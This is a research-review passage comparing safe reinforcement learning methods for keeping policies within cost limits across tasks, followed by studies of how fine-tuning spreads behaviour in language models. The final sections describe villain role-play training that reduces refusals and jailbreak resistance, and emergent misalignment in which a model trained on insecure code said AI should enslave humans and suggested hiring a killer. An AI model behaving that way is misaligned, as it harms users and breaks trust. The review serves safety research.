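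CRPO, one of two methods compared with the new one, adds all the rewards into one objective. On the half-cheetah with a much tighter limit of 0.005, the new method did better than CRPO on both reward and safety, as did a variant that also treats low cost as an objective so that the policy stays away from the limit. The other method, DeepMind's LP3, learns how to weigh the rewards and costs. On a walker task with a cost limit of 1.5, the new method scored more than 800 for movement, while LP3 scored a little over 250. LP3 did better on height, with about 800 against a little over 600. On a humanoid task, the new method scored about 600 for moving forward and at least 400 for moving left, compared with about 300 and 400 for LP3.

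Gu and colleagues suggest that their method earned more reward because its policies let the cost go right up to the limit. Even a small disturbance from another task could then push the cost over. Their experiments don't test for such leakage, because all the rewards in a task share the same limit. They also ran the half-cheetah with a looser limit of 0.3, but as a separate experiment. To test for leakage, they would have had to train one policy under both limits.

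*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies a single task with several limits. It calls two limits conflicting if the gradients of their costs point in sufficiently opposite directions, and redundant if the gradients point in nearly the same direction. In its driving example, staying in lane and avoiding collisions are redundant, while staying in lane conflicts with a minimum speed. Redundant limits make a policy too cautious because training counts the same danger twice. Conflicting limits can leave a policy stuck near its starting behaviour.

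GradS goes through the cost gradients in random order and keeps each one only if it neither conflicts with nor duplicates a gradient already kept. It then picks one of the kept gradients at random and scales it by the share of gradients kept. The paper compares GradS with "Vanilla", which uses all the cost gradients; a version of CRPO that picks one at random; and "Min-Max", which uses the cost that most exceeds its limit.

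In the Circle tasks, a simulated ball, car or drone earned reward for following a circular path. In the Goal tasks, a point robot or a car had to reach a target. The two-cost versions penalised high speed and either collisions or crossing a boundary. The three-cost versions also penalised low speed. The table gives the reward, then the worst cost as a multiple of its limit, so any cost above 1 is a violation. The Circle figures are averages over four learning algorithms, calculated from the individual results because some of the paper's printed averages contain arithmetic errors. The Goal tasks used one algorithm, PPO.

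| Task | GradS | Vanilla | CRPO | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle, 2 costs | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
| Car-Circle, 2 costs | 217 / 1.11 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 |
| Drone-Circle, 2 costs | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball-Circle, 3 costs | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car-Circle, 3 costs | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |
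| Drone-Circle, 3 costs | 551 / 1.01 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 |
| Point-Goal, 2 costs | 16.7 / 0.84 | 1.5 / 1.03 | 18.3 / 1.75 | 6.8 / 1.39 |
| Car-Goal, 2 costs | 30.6 / 1.11 | 0.2 / 1.12 | 31.4 / 1.03 | 2.7 / 1.20 |
| Point-Goal, 3 costs | 18.1 / 1.04 | 7.3 / 0.85 | 19.1 / 1.68 | 1.4 / 1.19 |
| Car-Goal, 3 costs | 2.2 / 0.98 | −2.2 / 1.28 | 9.8 / 1.93 | −1.2 / 1.63 |

CRPO earned the highest reward in all ten tasks but broke a limit in each. GradS earned the second-highest reward in nine of them. It exceeded the limit in five tasks, but never by more than 11%, so it reduces violations without reliably preventing them.

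An engineer would need to change GradS before using it to protect a strict task. If the strict task and a permissive one produce nearly parallel gradients, GradS treats them as redundant and drops one at random. Half the time it would drop the strict task's gradient, which matters more. The engineer could always put that gradient first in the list of gradients so that GradS never discards it, and also make sure that the final random choice selects it often enough.

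### When sharing helps

Kim and colleagues tested how well extra tasks reveal a shared rule, using an ant-like robot in a simulated maze. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalised for every step it spent doing so. The learning algorithm wasn't given the locations of the walls. It had to infer what experts were avoiding from their demonstrations on ten tasks with different starting points or goals. It searched for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the experts did not use, since a rule probably forbade it.

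A network trained on demonstrations from only one task put walls in the wrong places and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze, and the resulting policies matched the experts on both reward and cost.

This works because the walls are the same in every task. The algorithm considers only rules that all the experts obey. If experts on a highway drive fast, it rules out a general ban on fast driving, even if the experts in town always drive slowly. It could learn a ban that applies only in town, but only if its input distinguishes town from highway. Otherwise, permissive demonstrations could remove the rule that the strict task needs.

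Brunskill and Li (2013) proved in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn from other tasks without negative transfer. Their agent faces a sequence of tasks, each drawn from a small set of environments, and isn't told which environment it is in. It learns the first few tasks separately and groups those with similar rewards and dynamics. In each later task, it identifies the task's group and reuses that group's data. If it cannot identify the group, it keeps exploring as a single-task learner would.

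The proof concerns sample complexity, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best one. In later tasks, this number is no higher than for the corresponding single-task algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors. It can be much lower because it depends on the number of kinds of environment instead of the number of states and actions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the environments differ noticeably, that none is extremely rare, and that the agent can get from any state to any other fairly quickly. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid with three possible reward patterns, the agent did significantly better on the last of 150 tasks than on the first.

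The agent avoids negative transfer because it stores a separate model for each group of tasks and shares data only within a group. A neural network that uses the same weights for every task lacks this protection. The theorem also doesn't cover safety constraints. The agent couldn't distinguish two tasks with the same rewards and dynamics but different safety limits, so it would group them and learn one policy for both. For example, it could drive at highway speed in town and still satisfy the theorem.

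### What average reward cannot show

Meta-World results have the same gap. A success rate of 83% measures how often the arm completed its tasks, but not whether it hit anything on the way. In every GradS experiment, anyone who compared only rewards would have chosen CRPO, whose policy broke a limit each time.

Gu et al. and Yao et al. measure cost and show that gradient corrections can help a policy earn reward under shared limits. Neither paper compares a policy trained on both a strict and a permissive task with one trained only on the strict task, so their results don't show how much leakage occurs without the corrections or how much of it the corrections remove.

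The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could train one half-cheetah policy under limits of 0.1 and 0.3, with a label for the current limit, and another under 0.1 alone. Both policies would use the same algorithm and get the same amount of strict-task training. The difference in their cost at the 0.1 limit would measure leakage. Researchers could also record η⟨g, ∇C⟩ for each permissive update to check whether the first-order formula predicts that leakage.

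## Telling the policy which limit applies

If one policy has to obey several limits, the simplest remedy is to add the current limit, d, to its input. The policy then chooses an action from both the state s and d, so it can learn to drive fast when d is 60 and slowly when d is 10. A numeric limit is more useful than a task label such as "highway" or "town", because a policy trained at limits of 10 and 60 may behave sensibly at 30, while those labels give no guidance on a suburban road.

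A policy that is told the limit may still make little use of it. The limit may be one input among dozens of sensor readings, and much of what the policy learns, such as steering and balance, is the same under every limit. Networks also tend to respond smoothly to numeric inputs, so neighbouring limits produce similar actions. Suppose a policy trains at limits of 20, 40 and 60, and its costs are 30, 40 and 50. The average cost equals the average limit, but the policy exceeds the strictest limit by 10 because its behaviour changes too little from one limit to the next.

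A plot of cost against limit shows this. As long as a looser limit allows more reward, the cost should rise by about one unit for each unit the limit is raised. In the example, it rises by only half a unit. If a policy ignores its limit altogether, the line is flat.

### How CCPO fills in missing limits

Yao and colleagues designed Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization (CCPO) to make a policy respond properly to limits it never practised. The agent gathers experience at only a few limits, and the training procedure then extends the policy to others.

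This requires two estimates for every limit d: the future reward Q_r(s, a | d) and the future cost Q_c(s, a | d) that follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as it should under d. Learning them separately for each limit would take experience at each limit. CCPO instead writes both in the form

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d),

where ψ is a list of features of the state and action, and z is a list of weights that depends only on the limit. Suppose overtaking in a certain gap has features (3, 8), and the weights for future cost are (1, 0.5) at a limit of 20 and (1, 1.5) at a limit of 60. The cost estimates are then 7 and 15. If the weights change linearly with the limit, they are (1, 0.75) at 30, which gives an estimate of 9 for a limit under which the car has never driven.

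Yao and colleagues prove that the error of these estimates and the resulting violation at unseen limits both shrink as the number of training limits grows. The proof assumes that the true values split into features and weights in this way, that the weights are close to a polynomial function of the limit, and that the training limits are evenly spaced.

CCPO then updates the policy in two steps.

1. For each limit, compute a target policy q(a | s, d) proportional to π(a | s, d) exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η), where π is the current policy. The number λ is the price of cost, and η controls how strongly the estimates change the policy. A small convex optimisation finds the values of λ and η that keep the expected cost within d and the target close to the current policy.
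2. Train the network by supervised learning to reproduce the targets for all the sampled limits at once, without changing too much at any of them.

Suppose the current policy drives fast half the time. Driving fast has an estimated reward of 10 and a cost of 30, driving slowly has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5, and η is 4. With λ = 0.1, the target drives fast 59% of the time and has an expected cost of about 20. With λ = 0.4, it drives fast 18% of the time and has an expected cost just under 10. The first target suits a limit of 20 and the second a limit of 10, so the network learns from different examples for each limit.

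CCPO calculates the penalty weight on cost from its estimates instead of adjusting it after violations, so it can set a weight even for a limit it has no experience with. But if the estimates are wrong, the network will learn the wrong targets. The method also takes more computation because it solves an optimisation problem for each limit.

### Results at thirteen limits

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO on five tasks with simulated robots. In the Circle tasks, a ball, car or drone earned reward for moving in a circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe region smaller than that circle. In the Run tasks, a drone or a four-legged "ant" earned reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurred cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed threshold. The researchers trained all methods at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested them at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70, with 50 episodes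 for each of five random seeds.

Two of the baselines use the learning algorithms SAC and DDPG with a penalty on cost, and add the limit to the state. The other two train a separate policy at each limit, using PPO or TRPO, and blend the two policies whose limits are nearest. At a limit of 30, the blend is half the policy for 20 and half the policy for 40. At a limit of 10, it extrapolates by taking 1.5 times the policy for 20 and subtracting half the policy for 40.

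The table gives the average reward, then the average violation. The violation is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, or zero if the cost is within the limit.

| Task | CCPO | Limit as input, SAC | Limit as input, DDPG | Blend, PPO | Blend, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711 / 0.59 | 774 / 5.32 | 763 / 2.81 | 638 / 3.11 | 699 / 4.50 |
| Car-Circle | 406 / 1.60 | 332 / 12.18 | 449 / 14.48 | 440 / 9.09 | 461 / 7.84 |
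| Drone-Circle | 631 / 0.32 | 694 / 13.24 | 735 / 19.62 | 393 / 0.45 | 381 / 6.55 |
| Drone-Run | 459 / 0.23 | 356 / 8.66 | 245 / 11.33 | 399 / 9.46 | 462 / 47.97 |
| Ant-Run | 661 / 3.13 | 616 / 8.47 | 595 / 23.69 | 636 / 5.16 | 630 / 0.22 |

CCPO had a much lower average violation on every task than both baselines that take the limit as an input. The baselines earned more reward than CCPO on Ball-Circle and Drone-Circle, but less on Drone-Run and Ant-Run despite their larger violations.

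On Ant-Run, however, the TRPO blend was far safer than CCPO, with an average violation of 0.22 against 3.13, and its reward was only about 5% lower. Yao and colleagues write that all the baselines generalised poorly on this task, but their table contradicts this. They also state that a safer method counts as better, and by that standard the blend outperformed CCPO. On Drone-Circle, the PPO blend was almost as safe as CCPO but earned much less reward.

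Training the TRPO blend at six limits instead of three reduced its average violation on the four tasks other than Ant-Run from 16.72 to 12.49, still far above the 0.69 that CCPO achieved with three. When Yao and colleagues removed the value estimation from CCPO, its violation on Drone-Circle rose from 0.32 to 8.67. Removing the two-step update instead raised it to 2.36. Good estimates at unseen limits therefore seem to account for most of the safety improvement on that task.

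### What the averages leave out

These averages combine thirteen limits. An average violation of 13.24 could mean that the policy was about 13 over at every limit, or that it was about 86 over at the limits of 10 and 15 and complied with the other eleven. The second case would be much worse for a strict task. The average excess also doesn't show how often a policy broke the limit. The limits of 10 and 15 are stricter than any the policies had trained on, so a violation there may just be a failure to extrapolate.

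On Ant-Run, the SAC baseline had an average violation of 7.76 at the limits it had not trained on and 8.47 overall. It therefore did worse at its training limits of 20, 40 and 60 than at the new ones, so extrapolation cannot be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues think that three training limits were too few for the network to learn to tell limits apart. In their plots for each limit, CCPO's results change smoothly as the limit changes, which suggests that its network does use the limit it is given.

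The published averages are slightly inconsistent. CCPO's average violation on Drone-Circle was 0.47 at the ten new limits and 0.32 overall, but the overall average would be 0.36 even with no violation at the three training limits. The discrepancy is too small to change the comparison.

None of these figures measures leakage, because the table contains no SAC or DDPG policy trained at 20 alone. The blends include policies trained at a single limit, but these use different learning algorithms, and the table mixes their results with those of the blends. The experiment shows that limit-as-input policies can distinguish poorly between limits, but not how much the looser limits contributed to violations at the strict ones.

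### When the policy hardly responds to its limit

Clearer evidence comes from policies that learn offline, from recorded behaviour instead of trial and error. A common design is the decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent events and from targets for the rest of the episode. For the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), these targets are the reward it should still collect and the cost it may still incur. The cost target starts at the limit and falls as the policy incurs cost.

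In *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues varied the reward target and the cost limit on a navigation task, PointButton1. CDT's actual cost changed a lot with the reward target but hardly at all with the stated limit. When the two targets conflicted, the policy tended to pursue the reward. Its violations were especially severe under the strictest limits.

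Their own method, CoPDT, chooses a reward target to suit the remaining cost allowance. It learns from the recordings which future rewards are typical for a given state and allowance. It then samples several of these and picks a high one, or a lower one as the allowance runs out. In a test with ten limits on PointButton, it met every limit, and its cost fell as the limit became stricter.

Giving the policy the limit is not enough if tasks also differ in what they count as unsafe. For example, two roads may both allow 10 seconds of speeding per trip but have speed limits of 50 and 100. The 10-second allowance doesn't indicate how fast the car may go. CoPDT therefore also receives a recording of an expert doing the task. One network encodes the steps at which the expert incurred cost, another encodes the rest, and the average of these encodings over all steps becomes an extra input to the policy.

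Xue and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 26 tasks, and also one policy for all of them. This comes closer to testing for leakage than anything in the CCPO experiment. Sixteen tasks involve navigation. The other ten restrict the speed of five simulated robots, with two tasks per robot that differ in which speeds are unsafe. They trained and tested every policy at limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80. The table gives the cost as a multiple of the limit, so any value above 1 is a violation. The group averages are calculated from the individual results.

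| Method | Tasks | Separate policies | One policy for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Speed, version 0 | 1.23 | 12.29 |
| CDT | Speed, version 1 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| CDT | Navigation | 2.88 | 2.75 |
| CoPDT | Speed, version 0 | 1.38 | 2.96 |
| CoPDT | Speed, version 1 | 1.04 | 1.44 |
| CoPDT | Navigation | 1.04 | 0.97 |

Over all 26 tasks, joint training raised CDT's average cost from 2.19 to 4.20, but almost all of the increase comes from version 0 of the speed tasks, where the cost rose tenfold. Version 1 and the navigation tasks became slightly safer. If the joint policy had trained too little on each task, the navigation tasks should have suffered as well. Leakage fits the pattern better, because these results would follow if version 0 has the lower speed limit and the joint policy ran at speeds that only version 1 allows. The joint CDT policy had no input identifying the version, so missing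 information is enough to explain the result.

Short excerpts from an expert recording did not fix this. With them, the joint policy still averaged 11.57 on version 0, probably because violations are rare and a short excerpt may not contain one. With a full recording, CoPDT reduced the rise on version 0 to 1.58 times the limit, compared with 11.06 for CDT. CoPDT is also more cautious overall, with an average normalised reward of 0.38 in joint training against 0.57 for CDT, so better identification may not explain all of the improvement. But when Xue and colleagues removed the encoder of expert recordings from CoPDT, its safety became extremely poor.

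The comparison still doesn't isolate leakage, because joint training added 25 other tasks at once and the separate policies had themselves trained at both strict and loose limits. Researchers could measure the effect by training one policy on version 0 alone and another on versions 0 and 1, giving both the same number of updates on version 0.

### Describing the task in words

*CDCP* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a short expert recording with a written description of the task. Its nine simulated driving tasks differ in road layout and traffic density but may look much the same to the car. A pre-trained language model turns the description into numbers, and the recording shows which actions suit which states.

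The formulation maximises the average reward over all tasks, with a separate cost limit for each. In preliminary tests, a multi-task method without cost limits earned high rewards, but its costs were far above an acceptable level. Single-task safety methods, extended to all nine tasks, either lost a lot of reward or still exceeded the limit.

CDCP generates actions with a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a short sequence of actions remains. During training, it sometimes hides the reward and cost targets, so that the network also learns to predict noise without them. In use, it combines three predictions:

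ε = ε_0 + κ(ε_R − ε_0) + κ(ε_C − ε_0).

Here ε_0 is the predicted noise without either target, ε_R the prediction with the reward target and ε_C the prediction with the cost target. The coefficient κ sets how strongly the targets steer the result. After training, a developer can set a different cost target for each task. Guan and colleagues report higher reward and better safety than earlier methods. But the formula gives the same weight to reward and cost, so the cost limit influences the policy's actions but doesn't rule any out. A reward target that is too high could still push the policy past its limit, as it did with CDT.

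### Several limits at once

A task can also have several limits that change independently. A delivery drone might have separate allowances for collisions, flying too fast and flying too slowly. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing all these allowances to one sequence model is not enough. It trains a separate predictor for each constraint to estimate how much reward is realistic given what remains of that allowance. A router network weights the predictions and combines them into one reward target, and the policy then chooses an action.

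Each prediction is a bell curve, and the method multiplies the curves together, which gives more influence to predictions with smaller standard deviations. Suppose the collision predictor predicts a reward of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, while the speed predictor predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 5. With equal router weights, the combined target is 56. This is close to the speed predictor's estimate of a realistic reward but still above it, so the target is a compromise and doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet the strictest limit.

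Ni and colleagues tested combinations of limits that were absent from the training data. On nine tasks with three constraints each, they divided each cost by its limit and recorded the highest ratio. CORMA averaged 0.97 and stayed within all the limits on every task. A transformer that received the limits directly averaged 1.85 and broke at least one limit on every task. CORMA's reward was only slightly lower, at 82.4 compared with the transformer's 85.2.

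However, the new limits differed from those in the training data by no more than about 5% on average across the three constraints. In the CCPO experiment, the strictest test limit was half the strictest training limit. On one drone task, Ni and colleagues also tried differences of up to 15%, and CORMA again met the limits. With combinations that appeared in the training data, it met all the limits in 26 of 30 cases and never exceeded one by more than 9%. The four failures all occurred on tasks with three constraints.

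Keeping the predictors separate mattered, because a version with one shared predictor broke a limit in every test with three constraints. When Ni and colleagues trained the policy, predictors and router together instead of one after another, the average on four tasks rose from 0.94 to 2.48 times the limit. They attribute this partly to interference between the training objectives. The experiment shows that learning about one constraint can disrupt another, but all the constraints belonged to the same task, so it doesn't test leakage from a permissive task to a strict one.

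### Removing unaffordable actions

In all these methods, a network can still choose an action that it cannot afford. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, propose removing such actions before the policy chooses. Let Q*(s, a) be the lowest future cost that any policy could expect after taking action a in state s. With an allowance of δ left, the policy may choose only from actions for which

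Q*(s, a) ≤ δ.

If even the most careful driver would expect a future cost of 12 after overtaking, a car with an allowance of 10 may not overtake. This rule depends only on cost, so a larger reward for overtaking cannot change it.

The allowance then has to change as the episode goes on. In a predictable world, the agent can subtract each cost as it occurs. If chance plays a part, it may follow the rule and still reach a state where every action costs more than it has left. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update. Let V*(s′) be the lowest expected future cost from the next state s′. Ignoring discounting, the new allowance is

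δ′ = V*(s′) + δ − Q*(s, a).

Suppose the allowance is 10 and the chosen action has a lowest expected cost of 8, which leaves 2 to spare. The action itself has no cost, but it leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest expected cost is 1 or to one where it is 15. The new allowance is 3 in the first state and 17 in the second. The average is still 10, and the policy always has at least one permitted action.

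With exact values of Q* and V*, any policy that follows this rule meets the limit on average, provided some policy can. A single episode may far exceed the limit. In the example's unlucky state, the car may go on to incur an expected cost of 17, even though the original limit was 10.

The offline version of the method, called BCRL, first learns the cost values from recorded data. It then trains the policy on the recorded actions, pairing each with randomly chosen allowances large enough to permit it. Reckless driving in the data therefore serves as an example only for large allowances, which is a sensible way to reuse permissive data. But BCRL does not check actions while the policy is running, so the network might still imitate that driving when its allowance is slightly too small. An engineer who wanted a firm barrier would have to add a run-time check, which would be only as reliable as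 the learned cost values.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 tasks, with three limits and three random seeds, and its average cost was within the limit on every task. On the 21 tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, BCRL's cost averaged 0.57 times the limit and CDT's averaged 1.06, but BCRL's reward was lower, at 0.38 against 0.54. Individual results varied widely. On PointButton1, BCRL's cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been well above the limit. All the limits for a task used the same definition of cost, whereas a car that drives on highways and in town would also need cost values that distinguish between the two.

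### Language agents with a stated budget

Developers can also tell a language model its limit in words. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained agents to complete tasks within a budget. Most of their experiments use AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing Python code over several steps. The budget limits the number of steps, app calls or tokens (the units of text the model generates). At every step, the prompt states the total budget and how much remains.

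The researchers trained two versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each agent learned to handle one kind of resource at six budgets. Before this training, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%.

Stating the budget did little unless overspending also reduced the reward. Lamb and colleagues trained one agent with the budget in its prompt but rewarded it only for completing the task. It completed more tasks than the untrained model but complied poorly with the budget. Although it could read the limit in plain English, its spending was again about the same whatever the limit was.

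Agents that lost reward for exceeding their budget adapted to its size. The larger model did more in each step when it had fewer steps, making about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent rewarded only for completing tasks made about one call per step at every budget. Agents adapted less when the budget limited app calls instead of steps. With call budgets, they made many more calls on hard tasks, but the number changed little with the stated budget.

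Lamb and colleagues compared several penalties. A fixed reward of −1 for any overspending generally produced the best compliance, but agents completed fewer tasks within budget than they did under some milder penalties. Giving zero reward for overspending worked better than cutting the agent off at the budget during training, perhaps because the agent could learn from what it did after going over.

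They also tried learning a separate penalty weight for each budget, to avoid pooling tight and generous budgets. With this change alone, the agent's rate of success within budget averaged 7.5 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. Also penalizing the agent for how far it exceeded the budget reduced the gap to 2.9 points, the smallest of any method. The form of the penalty therefore matters too, even when each budget has its own weight.

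The improvement carried over to budgets the agents had not practised, including some outside the training range. With step budgets, it also carried over to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and to ASTRA, a separate test of personal-assistant tasks, without further training. ASTRA uses the same Python interface, so the agents did not have to learn a new way of acting. No method made the agents comply perfectly across all budgets and settings.

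A step budget is an unusually easy limit for a language model to follow, because the prompt gives the exact number of steps left. A model that writes fiction has no such count and must work out from the conversation which rules apply. Lamb and colleagues also did not train an agent on tight budgets alone, so their results don't show whether training with generous budgets made agents use too many steps under tight ones.

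## Judging the risk in fine-tuning data: what has spread in language models

Most experiments on spreading behaviour in language models fine-tune a model on one kind of data and then test it on something else. Before using their results to judge leakage, an engineer needs to check whether the behaviour in the training data was acceptable for that task. Villain dialogue is acceptable in fiction, so a study that trains on it and then counts harmful replies comes close to measuring leakage. Training a programming assistant to hide security holes in code when the user asked for working software shows how far bad behaviour can spread, but it doesn't test leakage from a permissive task because hiding the holes was never acceptable.

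A model trained on fiction can in principle learn that villainy belongs in stories, because the training data includes the stories. Code with hidden security holes has no such context, so a model trained on it may learn to harm users. Experiments with such code are therefore a poor guide to the effects of training on fiction, but they are more useful as a warning about forbidden examples that slip into a permissive dataset.

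### Villains in fiction

Developers have a reason to train models on villain characters, because general ability doesn't make a model good at playing them. In its tests, *Too Good to be Bad* found that villains were played best by GLM-4.6, which came only tenth in a general ranking of chatbots.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how such training affects refusals in *Beware of Your Po!*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of the 95 characters in RoleBench, a collection of dialogues. They then gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was a refusal. The average refusal rate fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. The average acting score, which measures word overlap with reference replies, rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

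The loss depended heavily on the character. The model that played Freddy Krueger, a murderer from horror films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one that played Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94.0%. All of them went through the same procedure, so ordinary forgetting can hardly explain the 70-point gap between Krueger and Catherine, and much of it must come from what the characters say.

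Zhao and colleagues also trained three models on ten of the characters. The table gives average refusal rates in per cent, first for plain harmful requests from three tests and then for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. SaRFT is the researchers' safer training method.

| Model | Plain: before | Plain: ordinary fine-tuning | Plain: SaRFT | Jailbreaks: before | Jailbreaks: ordinary fine-tuning | Jailbreaks: SaRFT |
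|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 78.8 | 46.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 30.4 | 35.9 | 39.5 |

With the same ten characters, Llama lost 22 points on plain requests and Gemma lost 7. After fine-tuning, resistance to jailbreaks improved slightly in Qwen and Gemma, but Llama's refusal rate fell by about 33 points. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless write that resistance to jailbreaks improved notably.

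These figures do not quite measure leakage, because each model learned one character from data that contained no strict task, so nothing in the data taught it when to stop acting. The result also depends on whether the character's profile was in the prompt during the safety tests, which the paper's main text does not specify. If it was, the tests detected harmful advice given in character, which is still a violation but is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Prompts alone can have a large effect. When Zhao and colleagues gave the original Llama model a prompt with unsafe guidelines, its refusal rate on one test fell from 91.4% to 63.3% without any training.

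SaRFT first estimates which training examples are risky. It runs the original model with two prompts, one that describes the character and one that adds unsafe instructions to that description. If the example's reply is more probable under the unsafe prompt, SaRFT flags the example. The model then learns the role from all the examples, but training penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour on the flagged ones. SaRFT flagged 40% of Krueger's examples and 20% of Hawking's, so an engineer could also use it to compare the risk of different characters before training.

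The penalty itself mattered more than the choice of examples. Llama refused 73.0% of plain requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.1% after SaRFT. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to the same share of examples, but chose them at random, Llama refused 82.9%. About 70% of SaRFT's improvement therefore came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data, regardless of which examples were used.

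### More villains, same amount of data

Datasets for different characters may differ in more than villainy, so comparing them leaves some doubt. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of villain dialogue directly. They hand-picked 21 villains, including Hannibal Lecter and the murderous computer HAL 9000, from RoleBench's 95 characters. They built six training sets of 25,458 examples each, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% villain dialogue, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each.

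As the share of villains in the role-play training data grew, the models' safety scores for offensiveness and bias fell consistently. Their acting scores for character knowledge and speaking style rose steadily, as did a score for hostile characters' behaviour in groups. This experiment is the better controlled of the two because every model had the same amount of role-play training, so the decline in safety must come from replacing other characters with villains.

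Its measure of safety is weaker, however. The scores come from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can recognise offensive, biased or otherwise harmful content. A model may choose the wrong option but still refuse to write anything harmful, or choose the right one and still produce harmful text. Tang and colleagues also plot normalised scores, which show the direction of the change but not how often the model gives harmful replies.

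Training specifically for better acting reduced safety more clearly. After ordinary fine-tuning on RoleBench, Llama-3-8B had an average acting score of 0.593 and a safety score of 0.550. Three methods that train on preferences between replies raised the acting score to between 0.614 and 0.632 but lowered the safety score to between 0.390 and 0.482. The pattern was less regular on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, where one of the three methods slightly improved both scores.

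Training a model to act better does not have to make it less safe. Tang and colleagues' method trains the model to write target scores for acting and safety before each reply. On the Mistral model, this raised acting from 0.673 to 0.711 and safety from 0.645 to 0.680. They then added training examples with high safety targets for the cases they consider most dangerous, in which the user's question fits the villain's story. For example, if a user asks the Joker about explosives, real instructions would fit the plot. With these examples, safety on the Mistral model rose to 0.722, but acting fell to 0.644, below its level after ordinary fine-tuning.

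A later study of role-play, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), found that character fine-tuning can produce a fluent persona while barely changing what the model internally treats as true. The character's beliefs also generalised only weakly. A more thorough kind of character training had a larger effect, especially on the bigger model. These results are consistent with the drop in refusals, because a model that treats Krueger as a part it is playing can still give dangerous instructions while it plays him.

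### Insecure code

The best-known evidence of broad spread comes from training a model on behaviour that nobody had permitted. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first published in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security hole, with no comment to warn the user. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests.

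The fine-tuned model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a GPT-4o judge rated the answers for harm. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a killer. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

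Betley and colleagues compared this model with others to find the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned in this way when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for teaching. They infer that the effect depends on the intent the replies suggest, and not just their content.

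Models that learned to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, even though they volunteered harmful advice elsewhere. A safety test that counts refusals, such as AdvBench, would therefore have missed most of the problem. The open-ended questions might also miss a villain model that is polite in ordinary conversation but no longer refuses dangerous requests.

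The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. The 20% figure is an average over eight selected questions in one format, so it doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

### Replications and rival explanations

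Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. Betley and colleagues report that training open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. In most model families, the rate increased with size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained four models on each of three such datasets, and all of them became misaligned. One had seen extra text about well-behaved AI during pretraining, but this gave it no meaningful resistance.

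At least one replication found a weaker effect. In an online discussion of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which introduced some of the advice datasets, a reader objected that the cleanest repeat of the insecure-code experiment on a Qwen model had found a rate of only about 5%. The reader conceded that even this might be surprising, since the test questions have little to do with code.

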